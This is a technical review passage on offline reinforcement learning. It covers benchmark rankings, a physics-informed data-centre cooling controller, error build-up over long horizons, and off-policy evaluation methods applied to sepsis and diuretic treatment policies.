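Algorithm rankings on tasks from one source predicted rankings on tasks from another less well than rankings on random groups of tasks of the same sizes predicted each other. The choice of tasks matters even within one collection. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets of the continuous tasks, and both measures ranked an algorithm other than ACT first in 25% of subsets with 10 tasks, 21% with 15 and 15% with 20. The evidence for many published methods comes from comparisons of about this size.

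### What JumpStart's scores leave out

The "expert" in these scores is whatever policy produced the batch, however bad it was. The optimality gap therefore measures only how far a method falls short of the old policy, not how far it surpasses it. On a pole-balancing task whose records came from a barely trained policy, BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC each scored 11.1 and ACT scored 1.5, yet all four have a gap of zero. Scores above 1 can raise the interquartile mean, but it discards the top quarter of scores, so it also leaves out an exceptional gain like this one. Both measures sensibly keep one task from dominating the average, but they undervalue the methods that a team would want if its old controller is poor.

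A score above 1 doesn't always require value learning either. Plain cloning scored 1.94 on one dataset from a hopping robot, probably because the old policy acted with some randomness, which a clone can average out.

The datasets also suit imitation. The 28 MuJoCo datasets (simulated robots and pendulums) and the Atari datasets each record a single policy, so they contain few different strategies to combine. The Atari batches are also small, with 100,000 steps per game. Value learning did well on Agarwal and colleagues' recordings of whole training runs, which contain 50 million. Filtered cloning's lead on Atari is therefore good evidence about small logs from one competent policy, but not about large and varied logs.

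ACT led on AntMaze with an interquartile mean of 0.88, which was close to the average of its records. A competent planner had helped to produce those records, so ACT's lead does not show that it can find better routes than the recorded ones.

Omi and colleagues also tuned every method on live simulator returns. They tried up to 200 settings for each algorithm and dataset, ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes, and ranked the methods by the best quarter of their settings. This required up to 20,000 live episodes per algorithm and dataset, or about 55 years on a cooling unit with one-day episodes. The rankings may therefore not hold for a team that can test only one policy.

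Some of the benefit of tuning carries over to new tasks. For six of the algorithms, Omi and colleagues took typical values from the best settings on other tasks and applied them to 25 new ones. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with these values, and 0.93 after full tuning.

### Which method to try first

IQL and ReBRAC were the strongest of the ten methods that Jackson and colleagues tested. ACT was not among the ten. Methods that learn a dynamics model beat cloning only on simulated walking and running.

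The properties of a dataset can also narrow the choice of algorithm. Omi and colleagues trained a program to recommend three algorithms based on these properties. On kinds of task it had not seen, its recommendations included the best algorithm 63% of the time, compared with 47% for always recommending the three algorithms with the best average performance overall. The most useful properties were the source of the records and the average episode length, while the size of the dataset mattered little.

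The table below combines these results with the theory. Its advice for random outcomes is based mainly on theory, and its advice for human demonstrations on only a few datasets. Plain cloning needs so little compute that it can be trained alongside the suggested method in every case.

| Type of data | Horizon | Quality of records | Need to beat the old policy? | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations with continuous controls | Any | Good | No | ACT |
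| Small log from one policy with discrete actions | Any | Good, with some weak episodes | A little | Filtered cloning |
| Complete episodes with predictable outcomes | Short | Mixed, with successes from every starting point | Only to match its best episodes | Filtered cloning, then return conditioning |
| Overlapping episodes with useful parts | Long | Few complete successes | Yes | IQL |
| Varied actions with random outcomes | Any | Mixed | Yes | IQL |
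| Varied continuous actions, including mistakes and recoveries | Long | Mixed | Yes | IQL or ReBRAC, then TD3-AWR |
| Varied records of a predictable machine, with a new reward | Short enough for the model to predict | Any | Yes | A dynamics model with a penalty for uncertainty |
| One controller that always acts the same way in the same state | Any | Any | Yes | None until the operator has varied some actions |

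## Getting more from a small batch

Logs from real machines are usually much smaller than the datasets researchers use to compare algorithms. A standard benchmark often has a million rows for one fairly simple simulated robot. Zhan and colleagues had about 180,000 rows from 20 months of logging in one server room and 140,000 from 15 months in another. An engineer who can't wait another year for more data can learn more from each row, but most ways of doing so add an assumption about the system.

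A small batch can be enough to train a controller for a building's cooling. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers trained for simulated buildings. The batch learners needed as little as a tenth of the data that ordinary off-policy learners needed, and they used up to 12.1% less power than the baseline controller. The batch had to include some poor decisions as well as good ones.

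### Repeated passes over the same rows

The simplest way to get more from a row is to train on it more often. Zhan and colleagues ran 500,000 policy updates. If each update used 256 rows, a common number, the learner trained on every row of the larger log about 700 times. Over that many passes, a big network can memorise the noise in individual rows, and in Q-learning these errors then enter the next round of targets.

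Normalising the signals inside the network limits how much fitting one row can distort the values of others. An ensemble also helps, because separately trained networks make different errors, but training ten networks takes roughly ten times as much computation. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a Q-learner with normalised features that learned a single policy for 40 Atari games and exceeded human-level scores, although the play recorded in the weaker of its datasets averaged only 51% of that level. The learner also had a larger network and a different loss function, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

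Overfitting seems to do less harm in imitation. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained imitation policies for simulated robot arms. After the error on held-out data began to rise, the success rate kept improving and ended far above its level at the point of lowest error. This may be because a policy that closely reproduces its training episodes also stays near them when it runs. The finding is about imitation, so it doesn't justify overtraining a Q-learner.

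### Symmetry and data augmentation

An engineer who knows of a symmetry in the system can use it to generate new records from existing ones. If a walking robot's left and right legs are identical, adding a copy of each row with the legs swapped doubles the batch. The copies contain the same noise as the originals, so they add less information than new measurements would, but they can fill gaps. For example, if a server room has two identical halves and the log contains only slow fans on the left and fast ones on the right, the mirrored rows supply the reverse. However, if one fan has a clogged filter, the mirrored rows are wrong, and the learner cannot detect the error.

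Data augmentation also uses approximate symmetries. A program might shift a camera image by a few pixels or add a little noise to a sensor reading, while keeping the recorded action and reward. The network learns to ignore differences of that size. The method fails where a small difference matters. For example, a shift of 0.1 °C is harmless in the middle of the permitted range but can be misleading at the limit, where the penalty begins.

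### Records without rewards or from other tasks

A row without a reward can still be used to train a dynamics model. An engineer who reconstructs rewards afterwards can also use one log for several tasks. For example, Zhan and colleagues multiplied their temperature penalty by 5 and by 10 and trained new policies on the same test records.

*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* also covers ExORL, a framework in which a program first explores without any reward and researchers then label its records for later tasks. This produces varied data but requires free exploration, which a hospital or power plant cannot allow.

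Records from a related task help if the two systems respond alike, so an engineer should check that first. Even rooms in the same data centre can differ. In the two that Zhan and colleagues studied, the cooling units used about 4% as much energy as the servers in one room and 6% in the other.

### Relabelling episodes with the goals they reached

Hindsight relabelling replaces an episode's intended goal with a state the episode reached. For example, a robot that sets out for one shelf and ends up at another has failed, but it has recorded a route to the second shelf. Each state can be paired with every later state as a goal, so one 200-step episode yields 20,100 pairs of start and goal.

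In the simplest version, a network learns to predict γᵏ for a goal that the episode reached k steps later. At γ = 0.99, the target is 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.37 for one 100 steps away. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transitive RL* that these targets are biased if the system or the old policy behaves randomly. Suppose an action leads to shelf A 90% of the time and to shelf B otherwise. Relabelling counts each accidental arrival at B as a success, so the action looks like a reliable way to reach B. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) reduce this bias in *GTRL* by weighting each relabelled goal by how reachable it was from the other possible next states.

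Relabelling is little use for a cooling unit, which has to save energy at every step and has no particular state to reach.

### Building physics into the data-centre controller

Zhan and colleagues' logs were small and covered few of the possible combinations of fan speeds. Each cooling unit had a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a conventional feedback rule that reacts to the unit's own sensors, and some fans ran at almost constant speed for long periods. Even if each of 11 units could only run fast or slow, there would be 2,048 combinations, most of them missing from such a log.

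The team therefore trained a representation of the room before learning a policy. An encoder compresses the roughly 80 state values and 22 action values, and other networks use the result to reconstruct the inputs and predict how the room will change. This training doesn't use rewards. The Q-function is then trained on the compressed values, so it doesn't have to learn the room's structure from rewards alone.

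The encoder is a graph neural network, which combines information only along specified connections. Engineers connected neighbouring sensors to each other and each cooling unit to the sensors it affects. If a sensor depends mainly on two units, only four combinations of fast and slow matter for its temperature. The log may contain all four even if it lacks the room-wide combination that the policy would choose. This reasoning fails if the engineers left out an important connection.

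The second constraint takes its name from time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics stay the same when time runs backwards. One network, f, predicts the change in the encoded state z under the encoded action u. Another, g, starts from the resulting state and predicts the change back. The two should cancel:

f(z, u) + g(z + f(z, u), u) = 0

If f predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.5 °C, g should predict −0.5 °C from the warmer state. If g instead predicts −0.3 °C, the mismatch is 0.2 and training adds its square, 0.04, to the loss. The reverse network g only has to recover the state that the room came from, so the constraint doesn't require heat to flow backwards, which wouldn't happen in a real room.

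The mismatch can be calculated without a recorded outcome, so it is available even for actions that are missing from the log. Zhan and colleagues added it to the objective of TD3+BC, and their policy maximises

λ Q(z, u) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch(z, u)

where u now encodes the policy's own action π(s) and a is the recorded one. The last term is an extra penalty where the forward and reverse predictions disagree. Agreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right, since two networks that both predict no change also agree perfectly. Training on recorded rows rules out this error near the data but not far from it, so the policy still needs the imitation penalty.

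Both additions reduced the model's prediction error over several steps, and the graph network helped most when the model predicted furthest ahead. Zhan and colleagues also found that a policy trained without the symmetry constraint used noticeably more energy at both low and high server loads. The evidence for the graph network comes only from prediction errors.

### The testbed and the production rooms

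Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and recorded 43,000 rows of data over 61 days. They compared their method with the unit's PID controller, a planner that uses a learned model, an earlier reinforcement-learning method for cooling called CCA, and three batch learners: IQL, CQL and FISOR, which is designed for safety limits. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a limit of 22 °C in the cold aisle. CCA and CQL sometimes used less energy but broke the temperature limit. Zhan and colleagues' method never broke it and was the most efficient of the safe methods.

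The testbed was much easier to control than a production room because the policy set one value, a target air temperature, instead of 22 values. The runs were also short. At high load, cooling energy was between 26.1% and 27.5% of server energy under the three policies with different temperature penalties, with no consistent trend. Differences of about one percentage point between methods may therefore be noise.

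In the commercial data centre, the comparison baseline was the default PID controllers. The operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy as a share of the servers' energy, which allows for differences in server load:

| Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, two days in May | 4.42% and 4.32% | 6.03% and 6.04% |
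| Learned policy, 4 units | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Learned policy, 6 units | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned policy, all units | 3.40% | 4.85% |

These figures correspond to savings of 14% to 21%. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without a safety violation. It generally slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider.

The percentages cover only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers that supply their cold water. In Room A, a 21% saving equals about 0.9% of the servers' energy, or 5 kW. The water temperature and pump speed stayed stable when the policy took control of all the units, so it does not seem to have shifted energy use to the chillers.

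The full-control figures come from runs of 24 and 55 hours in autumn, while the PID figures come from May, so the season may account for some of the difference. Two consecutive 14-day periods in Room B make a fairer comparison. The policy controlled only four units there, and it used a smaller share of energy than PID at every server load. The old controllers still ran the room's other six units and could make up for some of the policy's mistakes. The operator would not risk testing other batch learners in these rooms, so the production results don't show how much of the saving came from the physics-based design.

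### When a billion rows are not enough

In June 2025, Park and colleagues tested whether enough data makes such assumptions unnecessary by training standard methods on up to a billion rows, 1,000 times the usual number. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two large button puzzles, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. The records had no rewards, so every learner relied on relabelled goals.

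IQL, imitation learning and two other methods often levelled off far below a perfect success rate, and none solved all four tasks. Poor data coverage is an unlikely cause, because the same methods succeeded with fewer objects on data from the same scripts. Networks 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, helped on some tasks but still failed on the task with eight cubes. Ensembles and changes to the learning rate or batch size did not solve the problem either. These results are consistent with the success on 40 Atari games, where the learner had to play more games but no individual game became harder.

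Park and colleagues blame the horizon. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact relation for a fixed policy in a system without randomness, if the value at the end is known and there is no discounting:

error at the first state = e₀ + e₁ + … + e_H₋₁

Here eₜ is the amount by which the estimates at step t violate the Bellman equation. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and a typical eₜ is 0.1. If these errors are independent, the error at the start is about 0.1 × √1000 = 3.2. If they all have the same sign, it is 100. The training loss is 0.01 in both cases. More data can shrink each error, but a longer task has more errors to add up.

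Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary Q-learner's error on the simulated combination lock described earlier grew about a thousandfold when the lock's chain of states lengthened from 512 to 4,096. If the individual errors had been independent and constant in size, the total would have grown only 2.8-fold, so they must have become larger or reinforced one another.

Multi-step returns shorten the chain. The target adds up n recorded rewards before using an estimate:

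rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

A 1,000-step task then needs 20 updates instead of 1,000 to carry a reward back to the start if n is 50. The price is that the target includes the results of whatever the old controller did in those n steps, including its mistakes. Xu and colleagues approximate the combined effect as

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × loss + (1 − 1/n)² H² A²

where A is the average advantage of the recorded actions under the policy being evaluated. For H = 1,000 and a loss of 0.01, the error at the start is:

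| Steps per target (n) | Recorded actions lose 0.001 each | Recorded actions lose 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 9.8 |

Multi-step returns therefore suit a log from a competent controller and can do more harm than good with a log full of mistakes.

### SHARSA

Long horizons also make the policy itself harder to learn. Even with perfect values, the right first movement towards a distant goal may depend on the layout of the whole maze. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, splits the task into short segments to reduce both problems:

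1. Train a high-level policy to imitate where the recorded episodes went. Given a state and a final goal, it proposes a state to reach n steps later, called a subgoal.
2. Train a low-level policy to imitate the recorded action, given the current state and the subgoal.
3. Train a value function for subgoals on n recorded rewards plus the value of the state that follows.
4. To act, draw several subgoals from the high-level policy, pick the one with the highest value, and let the low-level policy choose the action.

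The value function estimates how well the old behaviour would continue from each subgoal. Its training never takes a maximum over actions, so it avoids the usual overestimation. Step 4 improves on that behaviour by choosing the best of several plausible subgoals. A variant, double SHARSA, also chooses low-level actions this way.

In the experiments, multi-step returns alone helped on many tasks. A two-level imitation policy helped on others, including the eight-cube task. SHARSA and its variant were the only methods with meaningful success on all four tasks, but they fully mastered none, and more data did not always improve their results. SHARSA assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short segment.

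### Later work on long horizons

Xu and colleagues confirmed the problem but argued against using a fixed n. In their version of the combination lock, 64-step learning failed as soon as the data contained any wrong actions, even when 88% of the recorded segments had none. Their method, HQL, compares each recorded action with several alternatives from an imitation policy. If the recorded action's Q-value is at least as high as that of the best alternative, the target continues along the log for another step. Otherwise it stops there and uses the estimate.

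HQL had lower errors than both one-step and 64-step learning at every length of the lock. After batch training on six groups of robot tasks, its success rate averaged 40%, compared with 21% for Q-chunking and 34% for the method in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026), which penalises value estimates that violate known inequalities between the values at different steps. After another million steps of live practice, HQL reached 74%, Q-chunking 45% and the long-horizon method 62%. Much of HQL's final performance therefore depended on new data. Its lead did not come from long targets, since 77% of its targets covered only one step and none covered more than six. HQL's weakness is that it evaluates recorded actions with the same Q-values it is meant to correct.

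Another line of work aims for a larger reduction. Multi-step returns divide the horizon by a constant, so a 1,024-step route still takes 16 updates at n = 64. Transitive RL instead joins two shorter routes at an intermediate state w:

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

where V(s, g) is γ to the power of the shortest distance from s to g. If each route splits in the middle, 10 levels are enough for 1,024 steps. The original algorithm picks w at random from the recorded route. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) always uses the midpoint and trains the short routes first. These methods apply only to reaching goals, and Transitive RL assumes a system without randomness. Chowdhury and colleagues note that under random outcomes the method favours the luckiest recorded routes, and that it never updates pairs of states that no single episode connects. They add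 an ordinary one-step target to correct both faults, and report the highest average success rate on 19 simulated tasks.

A dynamics model can also shorten the chain by predicting the effect of several actions at once. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MAC, which can simulate 100 steps in 10 predictions by covering ten actions in each. MAC did better than other model-based batch methods on datasets of up to 100 million rows.

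Its successor, *MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, 2026), works from camera images. It solved 95% of the trials in one group of button puzzles, compared with 22% for the best earlier method. Lengthening the horizon of two earlier methods did not help as much. MAC-v2 learns its image representation by predicting later states, rewards and recorded actions, and its performance dropped substantially when the team replaced this training with alternatives such as reconstructing the image. On ten tasks with mostly successful demonstrations, MAC-v2 and plain imitation both scored 80%.

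Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that using short segments can prevent a learner from identifying the best action, however much data it has. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. A learner that counts only the rewards within the segment will always choose the greedy action. This objection doesn't apply to SHARSA in the same form, because SHARSA adds the value of the state at the end of each segment. But if that state doesn't record whether the greedy action was taken, the value cannot include the coming penalty.

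More data of the same kind can make imitation slightly worse. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, policies trained on 10,000 episodes of a block-moving task did slightly better than policies trained on 50,000 from the same source. The difference was statistically significant, and a network four times larger did not remove it. Even with an unlimited supply of new episodes, multiplying the input position coordinates by 0.1 or 10 changed the success rate considerably, although the training errors were almost identical.

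These robot tasks typically last 500 to 5,000 steps. Zhan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their cooling system, which gives an effective horizon of 100 decisions, so error build-up was probably a smaller problem for them than narrow data. An engineer can check which problem a log has by training a value function for the old controller and comparing its estimates with the returns in held-out episodes. If the errors grow with the number of steps remaining, shortening the chain of updates is likely to help more than adding rows. If the errors are largest for rarely recorded actions, the log needs more examples of those actions.

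## Judging a policy before it is run

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from data that another policy collected. An engineer can compare value estimates for the old policy with the returns in the log, but the log has no returns for a new policy. Replaying the log doesn't supply them because, as *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) points out, the log contains rewards only for the actions that the old policy took.

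### Reweighting the recorded episodes

Importance sampling gives more weight to the recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Each episode's weight is a product of one ratio per step:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here π is the new policy and b is the behaviour policy. If the new policy takes an action 60% of the time and the old one took it 20% of the time, the ratio is 3, because the log contains only a third as many of these steps as the new policy would produce. The estimate is the average of weight × return over all episodes. It needs no model of the system, and it is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many batches, provided the probabilities are right and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

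One batch can still give a useless answer. Suppose the new policy is deterministic, so any episode that departs from its choices gets a weight of zero. The table shows how many of 10,000 episodes match it all the way through:

| Steps | Matches if the old policy agrees half the time | Matches if it agrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 313 | 5,905 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,487 |
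| 20 | 0.01 | 1,216 |

If the policy has a 50% chance of agreeing with the recorded action at each of 20 steps, there is a 99% chance that no episode matches at every step, which makes the estimate zero. If one episode does match, its weight is 1,048,576, and the estimate is about 105 times that episode's return. These errors would average out over many batches, but the engineer has only one.

The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

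ESS = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Four episodes with weights 1, 1, 1 and 7 have an effective sample size of 100/52, or about 1.9, so they carry about as much information as two equally weighted episodes. In the 10-step example, the effective sample size is about 10 out of 10,000. The formula uses only the weights, so it doesn't measure how variable the outcomes are. Ten matching patients are far too few to estimate a death rate of 5%.

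Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, so the estimate always lies within the range of recorded returns. It is biased in small samples, because with a single match it repeats that episode's return, but the bias shrinks as the data grow. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot change an earlier reward. In the example, 5,000 episodes help to estimate the first reward, even though only 10 help with the tenth. Per-decision weighting doesn't help when the only reward, such as a patient's survival, comes at the end.

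Another version avoids the long products. It weights each step by how often the new policy would reach that state compared with how often the old one did, regardless of the path taken. An episode whose early actions don't match the new policy can therefore still contribute through its later steps. Yin and Wang (2020) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* that, with finite numbers of states and actions, the squared error of such an estimate can fall to the order of H²/n for n episodes of H steps. With 20 steps and 10,000 episodes, that is a typical error of 0.2 in a return of up to 20, ignoring constants that depend on coverage.

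A large difference between the old and new policies can increase an estimator's error more than a long horizon does. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared two cases in which the old policy chose an action 10% of the time. The new policy chose it 12.5% of the time for 100 steps in the first case, and 90% of the time for 10 steps in the second. The largest possible weight was about 3.5 billion in both cases, but the estimators' errors grew more in the second. When the policies were similar and the episodes short, plain importance sampling was very accurate, with about a third of the squared error of fitted Q evaluation (described below).

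Doctors don't record the probability of each choice, so medical studies have to estimate the denominators of the ratios. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes 5% random choice into its model of the clinicians. With 25 possible doses, this would keep every probability at or above 0.2% and every ratio at or below 500. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) calculates the estimate with and without clipping the weights. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biased, so a large difference between the two results is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable.

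### Estimating values instead

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is fitted Q iteration with the maximum taken out. Each pass fits a regression model to the targets

r + γQₖ(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the policy under evaluation would take next. After enough passes, the average Q-value of the policy's actions in the starting states is the estimate of its return. FQE needs neither recorded probabilities nor matching episodes, so it gives steady answers over long horizons. But if π chooses actions that the log lacks, the answers depend on extrapolation, and they can be steadily wrong.

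A recent sepsis study shows how far off these estimates can be. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained CQL on the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients. The final reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death, so with 38.6% of the patients dying, the clinicians' average was about 0.23. The study also describes daily bonuses of up to 0.15 for better organ function and blood sugar. Even if every patient had earned the full bonus on all seven days, the clinicians' return would average only 1.28, but FQE estimated it at 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 1.87. It estimated the CQL policy's return at 1.94. FQE therefore seems to have overestimated the clinicians' return by at least 0.56, more than five times the policy's apparent advantage of 0.10. The comparison would still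 hold if the error were similar for both policies, which it may be, but the study gives no evidence of that. The narrow confidence interval reflects only the variation between patients.

One can also evaluate a policy by running it many times in a learned dynamics model and averaging the returns. This method has the same weakness, especially if the policy was trained in that model, as PPO was in the fusion comparison.

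Doubly robust estimators start from estimated Q-values and use the recorded rewards to correct them. Working backwards from the end of an episode, the estimate at step t is

V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γ × (estimate at step t + 1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where ρₜ is the ratio π/b for that step alone, Q̂ is the estimated Q-value and V̂ its average under the new policy. Suppose there is one decision, the new policy's action is really worth 10, and Q̂ puts it at 8. The old policy took this action half the time, but by chance only one of four recorded episodes contains it, with a reward of 9. Plain importance sampling gives (2 × 9)/4 = 4.5. The doubly robust estimate is 8 + 2 × (9 − 8)/4 = 8.5. With more data, the correction would close the remaining gap.

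Shao describes the doubly robust method as a response to the high variance of per-decision importance sampling. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extended it to sequences of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a further version whose squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. With enough data, the estimate is correct if either the recorded probabilities or the Q-values are correct. However, the importance ratios still multiply over long episodes, and hidden confounding can make both the probabilities and the Q-values wrong at the same time.

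### A lower bound instead of an average

A team about to replace a working controller may care more about how bad the new policy could be than about the best estimate of its return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* how to calculate a lower bound on the policy's true return at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

Rare but enormous weights make it difficult to bound a policy's expected return. In one test, a simulated car had 20 steps to climb out of a valley, and returns were scaled to between 0 and 1. A weighted return could in theory exceed a billion, although the largest among 100,000 episodes was about 316. Standard bounds have to allow for the theoretical maximum, and two of them gave lower bounds of −129,703 and −5,831,000, which are useless because no return can be negative.

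Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound for the capped values is also a lower bound for the policy:

true return ≥ average of the capped values − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2 × variance × ln(2/δ) / n )

Here n is the number of episodes, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With c = 100, δ = 0.05 and 95,000 episodes, the middle term is only 0.009. A twentieth of the data was used to choose c, and the rest to calculate the bound. The bound was 0.154, not far below the uncapped average of 0.191.

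Small improvements take a great deal of data to confirm. A second test used a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times per visitor. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, 12% more. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's return did not exceed the old policy's return until about two million episodes, when it reached 0.077. At five million it was 0.0803. A website with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect two million episodes in days, but a hospital with 7,000 suitable patients a year would need 286 years. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) notes that a tight bound of this kind can take 10 million episodes.

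Bounds that need less data give up the guarantee. One such method, bootstrapping, draws new batches from the recorded episodes at random, with repeats, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), it can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compared the two approaches on skewed artificial data, allowing an error rate of 5%. The guaranteed bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials, so it was much more cautious than necessary, while the bootstrap bound was wrong about 5% of the time. However, bootstrapping cannot make up for a tiny effective sample, because redrawing the same ten patients never produces an outcome that none of them had.

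Testing many candidate policies on the same data weakens any bound on their performance. If each of 20 bad policies has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate and keep the rest for one final test. The bound still depends on the system behaving as it did in the recorded data.

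### Sepsis and the AI Clinician

Medicine has tested these estimators harder than any other field because nobody may try an unproven policy on patients just to check an estimate. The best-known case is the AI Clinician, published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018. It learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its choices were better on average than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

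The second finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because a patient who is only mildly ill needs no vasopressor, so doctor and program easily agree, and the patient would probably have survived anyway. Gottesman and colleagues raised wider concerns about such studies in their 2019 guidelines, including unrecorded reasons for treatment and small effective samples. Sepsis studies commonly divide three days into four-hour steps, or 18 decisions. If a doctor had an even chance of agreeing with the program at each step, only about one patient in 262,144 would receive the treatment it recommended throughout.

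Later studies report the effective sample size, and it is often small. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 12,305 sepsis patients, a quarter of them for testing. Its method first labels decisions after which a patient declined more than similar patients did. It then learns a reward function that ranks good decisions above bad ones, and trains a Q-learner with that reward. The table compares one version of the method with five earlier methods. NFQ and D3QN learn Q-values, and the other three are forms of imitation.

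| Policy | Effective sample size (decisions) | Estimated return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| POfD | 91 | 3.85 | 18.6% |
| IC-GAIL | 251 | 7.44 | 18.3% |
| ACIL | 545 | 0.83 | 17.3% |
| NFQ | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| D3QN | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |
| Smart Imitator | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |

The effective sample sizes of the learned policies range from 80 to 1,266 decisions, or 0.2% to 3.3% of the clinicians' total. Several of these decisions may concern the same patient, so there may be even fewer independent cases.

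The two measures of quality also give conflicting results. Four of the five earlier policies are worse than the clinicians by estimated return, which comes from a weighted per-decision estimator, but all five are better by estimated mortality. D3QN has the lowest estimated mortality of the five but the second-lowest estimated return. In a second test, on diabetes, D3QN has the highest estimated return of the earlier methods but barely reduces the estimated share of patients with high blood sugar.

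Perera and colleagues estimated these death rates by grouping recorded patients by expected return and calculating the mortality in each group, without observing any patients treated under the learned policies. The figures therefore depend on the same kind of value estimates that are in doubt. For NFQ, higher expected returns sometimes went with higher mortality. Smart Imitator did best on both measures, which is encouraging, but its mortality estimate has a margin of ±0.01 percentage points, which is too narrow to cover the uncertainty of evaluating a policy on 860 decisions.

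### PROP-RL: changing treatment only where it matters

One way to get a larger effective sample is to learn a policy that seldom disagrees with doctors. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, did this for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. They had records of 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed extra oxygen. Each day, for up to eight days, the policy decides only whether to give the drug. Their procedure, PROP-RL, has five steps:

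1. Set aside the most recent year, 2019, as a test set, and split the earlier stays into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Compress 243 measurements per day with a neural network and group similar patient-days into between 20 and 160 states. Treat the grouping itself as a setting to tune.
3. Estimate the doctors' policy from how often they gave the drug in each state.
4. For every combination of settings, learn a policy with two restraints: it may not choose actions that doctors rarely took (as in BCQ), and it avoids uncertain states (as in MOReL). Where neither action makes much difference, hand the decision back to the doctor. Pick the settings with the best weighted importance sampling results across the ten splits, rejecting policies with a small effective sample, and retrain on all the data before 2019.
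5. Evaluate the final policy on the 2019 stays.

The chosen policy had 60 states. It left the decision to the doctor in 36 of them, followed the majority of doctors in 22, and went against the majority in two. In those two states it always gave the drug, whereas doctors had given it about a third of the time.

| | All 2019 stays | Stays that included either of the two states |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
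| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |
| Mortality under doctors | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality under the policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Estimated reduction, in points (95% interval) | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) |

These effective samples are far larger than those for sepsis, partly because there are fewer decisions and only two actions. Without the hand-back rule, no policy had an effective sample of even 10% of the validation set. Tuning on a single split with a single grouping could produce a policy with an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the doctors'.

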